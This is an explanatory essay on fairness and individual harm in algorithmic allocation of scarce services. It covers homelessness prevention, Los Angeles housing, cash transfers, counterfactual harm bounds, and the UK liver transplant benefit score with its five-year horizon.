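Kube and colleagues also tried a *bounded-loss constraint*, a rule that nobody may do worse than a baseline by more than a set amount. Their baseline was each household's predicted risk in the service it originally received, and the limit was 5 percentage points. This limit would block the exchange between the two households in the earlier example, because household 1's risk would rise by 10 points.

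| Assignment | Predicted re-entries | Better off | Same service | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,855 | – | – | – |
| Optimised | 2,611 | 35.07% | 43.69% | 21.24% |
| Optimised, no loss above 5 points | 2,644 | 26.08% | 57.21% | 16.71% |

With the limit, the optimiser prevented 211 re-entries instead of 244. Even with a limit of one point, re-entries fell modestly. Protecting individuals reduced the overall benefit only slightly here, partly because the average loss was already small compared with the average gain.

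The limit does much less to reduce the number of losers. It prevents losses for 455 households, but 903 fewer households gain, because an exchange or a chain of moves cannot go ahead if any household in it would lose too much. One household in six still does worse than before, though never by more than 5 points.

### Equal shares and equal results

Differing responses also make it harder for an agency to treat groups fairly. The agency might want each group to receive the same share of places and to do equally well afterwards. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* that an agency can achieve both only in exceptional circumstances.

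Suppose, to use figures from one of their examples, that 60% of one group and 40% of another would do well without help. An agency has places for 30% of people and gives them to 30% of each group, choosing at random within the group. For the two groups to end up equal,

(response in second group − response in first group) × share served = gap without help.

To close a 20-point gap when 30% of people are served, a place would have to raise the chance of success by 67 points more for a member of the second group than for a member of the first. No service could do this without harming the first group, since even one that always worked would raise the second group's success rate by only 60 points. The agency controls who gets a place, but not the initial gap or how much a place helps.

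Many agencies rank people by vulnerability instead. In Los Angeles, people seeking housing answer a questionnaire that scores them from 0 (least vulnerable) to 17 (most vulnerable). Jo and colleagues show that results will usually be unequal even if the score is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score have the same risk whatever their group.

Suppose that low-risk people do well without help 80% of the time and high-risk people 20% of the time. Two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second are at low risk, so the groups' success rates without help are again 60% and 40%. If the agency serves everyone at high risk, the gap closes only if the service raises a high-risk person's chance from 20% to 80%. If it has places for only half of them and chooses by lot, a gap of about 7 points remains even if every place guarantees success. This gap remains even though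 the score is accurate and the agency treats people with equal scores equally, because more of the second group started at high risk and there were too few places.

A similar problem worried officials in Los Angeles, where a 2018 report by the city's homelessness authority found that Black people received housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often. According to Jo and colleagues, an agency that considers both people's vulnerability and their responses can always narrow such a gap at least as well as one that considers only vulnerability, and sometimes better. An agency that also considers group membership can do better still, and can close the gap if there are enough places and the disadvantaged group's average response is at least as large as the gap. But rules against discrimination often forbid the use of race. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that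 an agency that gives weight to response may have to pass over some of the most vulnerable people.

### A price on every place

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* describes a waiting-list policy for Los Angeles that takes account of how people respond to different kinds of housing. It gives each kind of housing a number that stands for the good a place could do for somebody else. When a person arrives, a computer predicts their chance of a good outcome with each kind of housing and with none, subtracts the number for each kind, and puts them in the queue for the option with the highest result. Each place then goes to the first person in its queue.

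The two households show how a price can replace the optimiser. If the place in A has a price of 0.2 and B is free, household 1 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so it goes to B. Household 2 scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so it joins the queue for A. Any price between 0.1 and 0.3 has the same effect. Because the price doesn't change from week to week, a twin of household 1 who applied a week later would also go to B. The policy removes the arbitrary difference between twins, but by refusing both the better place.

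The designers calculated the prices from data on people whom Los Angeles assessed between 2015 and 2017, and tested the policy on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. Under the historical allocation, 59.46% of people had a good outcome, meaning they did not return to homelessness within two years. Based on modeled outcomes, the new policy would have raised this to 62.53%, or about 500 more people a year.

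The designers then required that minority groups be at least as likely as white people to receive housing, which lowered the figure from 62.53% to 62.51%. When they instead required that minority groups do at least as well afterwards, it stayed at 62.53%. The *price of fairness*, the fraction of the best achievable total that is lost to a fairness requirement, was therefore about 0.03% for the first requirement. It was too small to measure for the second because the unconstrained policy already came close to meeting it. Both requirements concern the averages of racial groups, so neither result shows how much protecting individuals would lower the total.

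In the designers' simulations, people waited 18 to 30 days on average for housing, depending on its type, compared with 213 to 373 days in the historical records. The waits were shorter partly because most people never join a queue under the policy. There was housing for only about 23% of those assessed, and everyone else learns on arrival that they will not get any. People with a weak predicted response avoid a long wait for nothing, but they also lose the hope of reaching the front of the queue.

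### Fair shares for groups, ranking within them

An agency can guarantee each group its share and still use predictions to choose among the group's members. *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (Almasi and Anahideh, 2025) presents one such method. (A *bandit* method learns which choices work by trying them.) The method first divides the budget among racial groups. It then ranks the people in each group by a score and serves them from the top until the group's budget runs out.

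In a simulation with delayed effects, based on records of students who needed financial aid, the method selected each group at 0.96 to 1.02 times the average rate, compared with 0.31 to 1.42 under a standard bandit method, where 1 is perfect parity. The method corrects imbalance between groups very well. But a group of 100 students with 20 awards has the same selection rate whichever 20 students receive them, so the group's fair share doesn't explain why the other 80 went without. A rule that makes recipients wait up to three rounds before getting the same award again may give some of those 80 a turn, but it doesn't guarantee a turn for any of them.

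Almasi and Anahideh describe the chosen students as the most responsive, but their score adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted outcome and doesn't measure how much aid improves that outcome. Suppose one student would have a grade average of 3.5 without aid and 3.6 with it, while another would have 2.4 without aid and 2.9 with it. If the predictions are equally certain, the score ranks the first student higher, although aid would help the second five times as much. A policy that ranks people by outcome can therefore take help away from those who need it more and would gain more from it.

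Almasi and Anahideh defend protecting groups instead of individuals by arguing that the law does the same. American employment regulators, for example, compare the rates at which employers select members of different groups. Almasi and Anahideh also point out that when effects appear at different times, it is hard to tell at the moment of decision which people are similar enough to deserve similar treatment. Their method could also protect individuals within each group if the budget is large enough for both.

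### Those who gain most or those in greatest need

Many public programmes aim to help the people who would be worst off without help, regardless of how they would respond to it. This choice is partly moral, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it fits common intuitions about who deserves help. It is also practical, because an agency can use its existing records to estimate the risk people would face without help, while their response to help is much harder to estimate.

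If the people in greatest need also gain the most from a service, giving them priority also maximises the total benefit. This was largely true in Kube and colleagues' study, where the optimiser favoured people without homes, and in Los Angeles, where the most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most from housing. In other programmes, the people in greatest need gain less than others, so giving them priority conflicts with maximising the total benefit.

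The clearest case is a charity's cash payments in rural Kenya. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) predicted how much each of 4,749 eligible households would consume without a payment and how much a payment would add. They compared the most deprived half of households with the half that would gain most (a household could be in both). Consumption per person was 45% lower in the deprived half, but the payment raised consumption 64% more in the half that gained most. Larger households with middle-aged heads tended to gain most, while households with young or old heads were more often deprived.

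A planner can combine the two aims in one objective. If a household would consume Y without help and the payment adds Δ, it contributes W(Y + Δ) to social welfare with the payment and W(Y) without it, where W is a concave function. The more sharply W curves, the more it favours the poor. On the averages alone, a planner would prefer to pay the deprived half only if they valued its extra consumption over 1.64 times as much as the other group's. When Haushofer and colleagues did the calculation household by household, the planner chose at least as many of the households that gained most as of the most deprived, across the usual range of curvature. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

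*Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation* (2024) reports a second case, from Morocco, where more deprived children benefited less from cash payments to their families. One suggested explanation is that a little more schooling and food at home were not enough to bring very poor children to the level at which their maths test scores could improve. If so, the test may have missed gains that mattered to those children.

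Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a general pattern across five randomised trials, including trials of grants to very poor families in India, acupuncture for headaches and small classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk explained little of the variation in how much individuals gained. When they gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate very accurate predictions, choosing people by response did much better than choosing them by risk. This was usually true even for a planner who strongly preferred to help people at high risk.

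But real agencies cannot know outcomes in advance, and in most of the trials the available data were not good enough to predict individual responses accurately. The case for serving those who gain most is therefore strongest for an agency with far better data than most have. An agency that acts on poor estimates may turn away people in great need and serve others who gain no more.

Need is easier to predict, but still not easy. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used German records of more than 270,000 jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. Their model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical of predictions about people's lives. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted over a year. An office that could screen the 25% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 56% of those out of work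 for that long and miss the other 44%, although the policy exists to help them. To find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also compared the value of better predictions and more staff. Under the conditions in which most such programmes operate, screening an extra 1% of people finds more of the worst-off than improving predictions to explain an extra 1% of the variation, so an office should prefer more screening unless it costs much more. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. Unlike better prediction, extra capacity also lets the office reach more people without dropping anyone it already serves.

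Finding people in need helps them only if the service works for them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure success by the share of the worst-off whom an office finds, and assume that effective help follows. In Kenya, some of the poorest households may have gained little from cash because they had no business to invest in or no access to credit, which may also be why they were poor. A different service might have helped them more. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government could give cash to the households that gain most from it while working to remove the barriers that hold back the most deprived. A planner with only one service to allocate cannot do both. If it goes to those who gain most, the disadvantages that made a household poor can also keep it from getting the service.

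## Harm that averages cannot show

Kube and colleagues could list the 21% of households whose predicted risk rose. But each prediction was an average for households with the same recorded features. A group that does better on average may still contain households that do worse, and nobody can identify them, because nobody sees how a household that went to a shelter would have fared with prevention. Even a policy that gives every group its best option on average can therefore harm some of the group's members.

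### What a trial leaves open

Suppose a trial offers a service to people chosen at random, and everyone then does either well or badly. The service helps people who would do well only with it and harms people who would do well only without it. Everyone else would have the same outcome either way. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of people harmed the *fraction negatively affected*.

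Say that 60% of treated people and 50% of untreated people do well. The share helped must then be 10 points larger than the share harmed, but these three populations would all produce the same trial results:

| | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Well either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Badly either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

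In general, let μ₁ be the share who do well with the service and μ₀ the share who do well without it. The share harmed cannot exceed μ₀, because the service can only harm someone who would have done well without it. It cannot exceed 1 − μ₁ either, because everyone harmed does badly with the service. So

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁),

which here gives a range from 0 to 40%. These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them fits the data. A trial with a million participants would leave the same range.

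### Narrowing the range

Personal characteristics can help. Suppose the same population is half younger and half older people, with these results:

| | Do well without service | Do well with service | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 40% | 0–10% |
| Older | 90% | 80% | 10–20% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 5–15% |

Averaging the two subgroups' bounds narrows the range from 0–40% to 5–15%. Because the lower bound is now above zero, giving everyone the service must harm somebody, although the average effect is positive. The lower bound is above zero only because the older people do worse on average with the service.

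A planner who gives each subgroup the option with the best average outcome will serve only the younger people, and 65% of the population will do well. This removes the harm that can be proved from the data, but up to 10% of the younger people may still be worse off than without the service, and up to 10% of the older people may be missing a service that would have helped them. Kallus shows that, under such a policy, the share of people who would have done better with the other option is at least zero and at most the average across subgroups of the smallest of μ₀, 1 − μ₀, μ₁ and 1 − μ₁. Here the upper bound is 10%. It is zero only if, in every subgroup, the outcome is certain under at least one option. The lower bound is always zero, so the trial data can never be used to prove that the policy has given anyone the wrong option.

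Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with public and private job counselling. Changing from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share of people back in work within six months, so a government might well do it, especially if it saved money. The lower bound on harm was zero until personal characteristics were included, which raised it above zero even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore have found work within six months with private counselling but not with public counselling. The same was true of a change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. However, the characteristics predicted employment rather poorly and tightened the bounds only somewhat.

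Another way to narrow the range is to assume something about how a person's two possible outcomes are related. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use their correlation, ρ, and show that

share harmed = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)).

In the original example, the share of people harmed is about 0.20 − 0.245ρ. Doctors might expect ρ to be positive, because a patient in good general health tends to do better with or without treatment. If so, the treatment harms at most 20% of people, not 40%. If they also believe ρ is at most 0.5, the treatment harms at least 8%, even though its average effect is positive.

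The trial cannot show how surviving with the treatment correlates with surviving without it, and a wrong assumption about this can hide a lot of harm. In Mueller and Pearl's imaginary example, no man would survive both with and without the treatment, so the correlation is negative. A doctor who assumed it was not negative would have estimated that the treatment harms at most 11% of men, about half the true 21%.

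Even an exact figure would not show how the harm comes about. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, separate a treatment's direct harm from harm that passes through an intermediate effect, such as a drug's toxicity. Direct harm means that the drug would make a patient worse off even if toxicity stayed at its level under standard care. Indirect harm means that the change in toxicity makes the patient worse off. The two need not add up to the total. In one example, each path harms a different half of the population, but the other path makes up for it, so nobody ends up worse off. A designer who knew this might try to keep the helpful path and block the harmful one. Data can only put bounds on the share of people harmed through each path, too, and the bounds require the further assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both the intermediate effect and the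 outcome.

### Putting a cap on harm

If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, a planner who maximises the average will treat the whole group. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use this example to argue for policies that also limit the chance of harm. The planner still seeks the best average outcome, but must keep the share of people whom treatment leaves worse off below a set level.

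*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) derives the best policy under a cap on the share of people harmed. This policy treats a group only if the share helped is more than 1 + β times the share harmed, where β rises as the cap gets tighter. With no cap, β is zero and the planner treats every group that gains on average. Since nobody knows the share harmed, a cautious planner uses its upper bound.

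That caution can mean that fewer people do well. In the example with younger and older people, serving all the younger people might harm up to 5% of the whole population. Under a cap of 2%, the planner can serve only two-fifths of them, perhaps chosen by lot, and the share of the population who do well falls from 65% to 56%. Nine fewer people per hundred do well, while at most three harms are avoided, and possibly none. If the planner assumes that ρ is not negative, the largest share of younger people who could be harmed falls from 10% to 6%. The planner can then serve two-thirds of them, and 60% of the population do well.

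The loss was smaller in Wu, Jiang and Luo's simulations, where a 5% cap reduced the share of people harmed from about 15% to 5% and the share who did well from 56% to 52%. They also studied records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter threaded into the right side of the heart to monitor it. A policy that maximised estimated 30-day survival would have used the catheter on 75% of patients. The most cautious policies with a 5% cap would have used it on 38–40%, about as many as the doctors did, but on different patients. Under these policies, estimated survival was higher and estimated harm was lower than under the doctors' choices.

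When the cap prevents a planner from treating everyone who would gain on average, the planner must choose which groups to treat first. Scauda and colleagues show that the planner should often rank groups by their average gain divided by the maximum possible harm. In one of their examples, a better treatment raises one group's chance of a good outcome from 15% to 65% and another's from 55% to 95%. The first group gains 50 percentage points, but up to 15% of its members may be harmed, a ratio of 3.3. The second gains 40 points with at most 5% harmed, a ratio of 8, so it is treated first. If there are several treatments, the best policy under their conditions either gives people the best treatment for their group or leaves their treatment unchanged, rather than giving them an intermediate one as a compromise.

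All these policies depend on estimates, which may be wrong. Jin and Egami's method guarantees the cap for data from a randomised trial of any size, even if the predictive model is poor, though a poor model may reduce the benefit. It treats a new person only if there is strong enough evidence that treatment would not harm them. Since nobody can observe harm in the trial, the method uses a visible stand-in, such as a bad outcome in a treated participant, because only treated participants who did badly can have been harmed. Jin and Egami tried the method on an AI-powered intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and it kept harm within the cap.

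For decisions made one after another, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for estimated harm from each recorded outcome, then learns a policy from the adjusted data. The penalty can reflect both how often people are harmed and how much they lose, while a cap on the share of people harmed ignores the size of their losses.

Another weakness of that cap as a protection for individuals is that it applies only to the population as a whole. A policy that harms 5% of the population could harm 20% of a group that makes up a quarter of it, and no one else. Kube and colleagues' five-point limit applied to each household separately, but only to its predicted risk. An agency worried about both problems would need both limits.

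### Should harm that nobody can observe guide decisions?

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. *Counterfactual harm* happens when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. *Interventionist harm* happens when a person gets a treatment that has worse results on average than the alternative for people with the same relevant characteristics. A trial can measure interventionist harm, but it can usually only put bounds on counterfactual harm.

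Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach, but they raise serious difficulties for the counterfactual one. If a patient dies after treatment, nobody can normally find out whether the patient would otherwise have lived, so nobody can check directly whether a policy kept harm below its cap. Planners also have to decide how to handle the range of possible harm, and guarding against the worst case can lead to different decisions from minimising possible regret, however much data they collect. If the outcome is death, a policy that limits counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than one that maximises survival. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

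Defenders reply that averages miss important harm, such as the deaths of the men whom Mueller and Pearl's treatment kills. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that averages are enough if doctors use all the data. Mueller and Pearl's second dataset records what happened when people chose for themselves. Combined with the trial, it implies that 70% of men would choose the treatment, and all of them would die without it. The other 30% would refuse it, and all of them would die with it. If doctors treat only the men who want the treatment, 70% of men will survive, compared with 49% if every man is treated.

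Sarvet and Stensrud also proved a general result about trials that researchers can properly combine with data on people's own choices. The combined data prove counterfactual harm exactly when they prove that treatment has worse average results either for those who would choose it or for those who would not. So researchers do not need counterfactual reasoning to detect harm. But the two approaches can lead to different decisions, because a cautious cap also guards against harm that the data do not prove but cannot rule out.

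A further objection is that trying to minimise counterfactual harm can send a doctor round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
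| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who starts with no treatment and switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms will move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would have done better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The comparisons form a circle because the doctor counts harms without considering how large they are, and compares each option only with the previous one.

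Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that concern about counterfactual harm is coherent. They prove that it satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory if preferences range over everything that could have happened to a person, not just what did happen. A planner who compares options two at a time, judging each by the other, can end up with circular preferences, but there is also a way of ranking realised outcomes that always avoids this.

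Koch and colleagues also respond to an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. A player must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. If the two results are independent, in 6 cases out of 42 the player would survive the safer game but die in the other, and in 5 the reverse is true. Someone who gives a life saved by the safer game half as much weight as a death it causes would compare 3 with 5 and choose the more dangerous game, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to bail. Suppose 1/6 of defendants would be rearrested if a judge released them without conditions and 1/7 if the judge set cash bail. Bail would prevent a rearrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

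Giving harm extra weight is reasonable in the courtroom because release is a natural baseline and bail is something the state does to a person. Neither game of roulette is a natural baseline. But a judge could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by counting bail itself as bad, as Koch and colleagues' discussion of ordinary utilities implies. Their proof shows that a planner can consistently give harm extra weight, but it doesn't show whether a planner should or how much weight to give.

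The objection about extra deaths is also weaker in some cases than in others. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson used a model based on trial data to find drug doses that were just as effective but much less harmful by their measure. For Mueller and Pearl's example, Scauda and colleagues suggest treating women before men if there is not enough of the treatment for everyone. The treatment raises survival by 28 percentage points in both groups, so treating women first does not change the expected number of survivors, but it avoids killing men who would have lived without it.

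## A five-year horizon in the objective: liver allocation in the United Kingdom

A planner can predict people's responses well and still harm some of them by counting those responses over too short a time. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by transplant benefit, but it counts survival only up to five years. For a 30-year-old who might live for decades with a new liver, the ranking ignores every year after the fifth. Five-year survival is a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the one that matters, and optimising it moved livers from younger patients to older ones.

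### How the score works

The scheme covers livers from donors who die of brain death. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed, and a few other groups, come first. For everyone else whose blood group and weight suit the liver, a computer calculates a *Transplant Benefit Score*, and the patient with the highest score is offered it. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor.

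One statistical model estimates S₁(t), the probability that the patient will be alive t days after receiving this liver. Another estimates S₀(t), the probability that they will be alive after t days with no transplant. The score adds up the difference for each day:

score = Σ (S₁(t) − S₀(t)), for t from 1 to 1,826.

The score is the number of extra days of life that a patient can expect from the liver within five years (1,826 days).

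In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The older and younger groups had the same median severity on UKELD, a British scale based on blood tests. Their median benefit scores were far apart:

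| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores are not exact differences between the rows above because every figure is a median.)

Younger patients score lower almost entirely because they can expect to live 598 days longer without a transplant, and the calculation subtracts those days. They could make up for this by outliving older recipients after a transplant, but the calculation counts only the first five years. Most recipients of any age survive that long, so both groups come close to the maximum of 1,826 days and differ by only 26 days.

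The effect was strong enough to outweigh how ill people were. Some patients aged 60 or over could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, which is too mild to qualify for the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which marks highly urgent disease. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. His claim is somewhat more absolute than the modelling supports.

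Narayanan and colleagues also point out that predicted survival after a transplant is so similar for most patients that the score mainly measures how soon they would die without one. In practice the scheme ranks people largely by need, although its designers chose to rank by benefit so that survival after the operation would count too.

### Counting beyond five years

A rough calculation, which does not use the official model, illustrates how much the horizon matters. Suppose one patient from each age group has the median figures above and, without a transplant, faces a constant daily risk of death set to match the predicted 861 or 263 days. Suppose also that 83% of patients like either of them are alive five years after a transplant, the rate for adult non-emergency patients in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*. After that, suppose younger survivors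 live another 25 years on average and older survivors another 12, again with a constant risk of death.

| Horizon | Younger patient's score | Older patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 706 | 1,317 |
| 10 years | about 1,930 | about 2,560 |
| 20 years | about 3,940 | about 3,910 |
| Lifetime | about 8,100 | about 4,950 |

Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains about 22 years and the older one about 13 and a half. The figures of 25 and 12 years are invented, but the younger patient still ranks first over a lifetime as long as younger people who survive the first five years go on to live at least 2.6 years longer than older people who do.

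Doubling the horizon to ten years would probably not have changed the order. Even if no younger recipient died between years five and ten, the older patient would still rank first unless older recipients who had reached year five lived for an average of less than two and a half of the next five years. A score meant to reflect a lifetime's gain would have needed a much longer horizon.

The designers chose five years because their data went no further. They had even less data on patients without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in 2021 that few people were still on the list after two years, so its statisticians had to estimate the later part of the survival curve with help from other registries. The records were also skewed. Doctors had generally transplanted the sickest patients first, so a patient's time on the list often ended just when their risk of dying was highest. A model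 that ignores this underestimates the risk of waiting. The statisticians who built the original model tried to correct for it by reweighting the records, but their estimates still had wide margins of error. The figure of 861 days that younger patients can expect without a transplant is therefore less certain than it looks, and so is the low score based on it.

A longer horizon would require even more guesswork, but stopping at five years is itself a poor guess because it values every later year at zero.

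### The proxy or the total?

Younger patients might have lost out because the scheme counted survival over five years instead of a lifetime, or because it gave each liver to whoever would add most to total survival. Changing one feature at a time helps show which was responsible.

The five-year count put younger patients behind. The younger patient in the illustration ranks first if the planner still maximises the total but counts whole lifetimes. Keeping the five-year count and giving the liver to whoever would be worst off without it still puts the older patient first, with 263 days against the younger patient's 861.

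Maximising total days of life would still harm some patients if the count covered a whole lifetime instead of five years. An older patient expected to live less than nine months without a transplant would lose the liver to a younger one expected to live nearly three years without it. Some people will find that fairer, since the younger patient has had less life so far. Trivedi said that patients also objected to the existing bias against younger patients because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it in childhood, while older people's disease more often came from habits such as drinking. A total of days does not include how long patients have already lived or how they became ill, whatever the horizon.

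Maximising a total also does not guarantee any particular patient a transplant. The British Liver Trust explains that the scheme mostly ignores how long people have waited, because research found that waiting time did not help to identify the patients who had the greatest need, would live longest after a transplant or would benefit most. Someone who keeps scoring just below the top patient can therefore wait indefinitely.

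Even a planner who cares only about total years of life shouldn't always give today's liver to the person who would gain the most from it. S₀ describes survival with no transplant at all, but a patient who misses one liver may get the next. Suppose a second liver will arrive in a year, and that the younger patient in the illustration has a 70% chance of living until then and the older patient a 25% chance. If the older patient gets the first liver and the younger one the second, they can expect about 32.8 years of life between them, compared with about 29.2 in the opposite order. This is a reasonable argument for treating the older patient first, but it depends on the younger one getting the second liver in time and in good enough health to do well with it. Under the scheme, another older patient with a higher score may have joined the list by then.

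Counting days of survival also ignores what those days are like. In the main ranking, a day of misery on the waiting list counts for as much as a day of good health after a transplant. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes accounts from people who could not work or sleep while they waited, and reports that some had considered suicide. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.) The scheme has a separate queue for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose suffering is poorly reflected in their risk of death. A random draw sends about one in ten of the relevant livers to this queue, which runs by waiting time.

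### Patients with liver cancer

In the scheme's first three years, excluding the months in 2020 when NHS Blood and Transplant suspended the ranking because of the pandemic, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. The main problem was the survival models rather than the five-year limit. The statisticians had built separate models for people with and without cancer, and together these predicted that a patient would live longer on the waiting list with cancer than without it, everything else being equal. Narayanan and colleagues note that inspecting either model alone could not have revealed this. Someone had to change the diagnosis of an imaginary patient and compare the two predictions.

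Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the models missed. The cancer data were also limited. The original waiting-list model for cancer used complete records of 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for the other model, and had especially little information beyond two years. NHS Blood and Transplant also found that its survival curves changed a great deal depending on which year of registration it used as the starting point. The original models had treated every new patient as though they had joined the list in the earliest year, 2009 for cancer and 2006 for everything else. There was no good reason to treat a patient joining in 2018 that way, and the choice affected who got a liver.

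For the revised models, the statisticians more than doubled the number of cancer records, assigned new patients to the most recent group of years and compared 14 simulated versions of the scheme. The new estimates came into force on 4 October 2022, more than four years after the launch. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant corrected the scheme again so that being in hospital no longer affected the scores of patients without cancer, but it kept the five-year limit.

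Benefit can be measured without splitting patients in this way. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a score that uses a single model for patients with and without the most common liver cancer. Defenders of the British scheme also made a medical argument. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay cited a letter in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't explain why a patient with cancer should be predicted to live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

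### What the scheme achieved

The main argument for the scheme is that it reduces deaths among people waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), an evaluation in the *Journal of Hepatology*, compares simulations of allocating livers by survival on the list alone, by survival after transplant alone, and by the difference between them. Allocating by the difference performed best when judged by deaths on the list and total years of life. In the first two years after the scheme launched, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer from the day they joined it. Both changes were too large to put down to chance, and survival after transplant did not worsen.

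The Edinburgh modelling study is critical of the score but also reports that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates became equal across the age range. Older people had presumably been dying more often before, since livers had moved towards older patients. Anyone who thinks people on the same list should have the same chance of surviving the wait has a reason to prefer the new scheme, even if it gains fewer years of life in the long run.

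The score's contribution to this improvement is harder to determine, because the scheme replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time. Sick patients in badly served regions could have gained from that change whatever formula the new list used. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from the national list, a better measure of need, or both.

Later results are also less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows the scheme to September 2025. Between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Within two years, the figure was 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of these years,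 but the clear gain of the first two years has not held in every year since.

Critics of the score would prefer one based on severity, such as MELD, which programmes in the United States and much of Europe use. The Edinburgh researchers found that those programmes did not prioritise by age. But severity scores have faults too. A second letter to *The Lancet*, by Qu and Schmelzle, cited in the same reader's comment, concerns MELD's problems with cancer patients. Programmes that use MELD have tried various adjustments for cancer, but according to the proposal for a single benefit model, cancer patients still have better access to livers and lower death rates than other patients. A score that ignores age may also underestimate the danger to an older patient who will die sooner than a younger one with the same blood results. The old British system also ranked people by a statistical formula,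 so restoring it would not return decisions to doctors' unaided judgement.

The score also determines only a minority of transplants. Of about 6,600 transplants from deceased donors between the launch and September 2025, some 2,400 used livers that patients in the main ranking had accepted through named offers. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped went to individual hospitals, where doctors chose the recipient. PSC Support called this route "a lifeline" for some of its patients. It gives a younger person with a low score another chance of a transplant, but that chance depends on which hospital is treating them.

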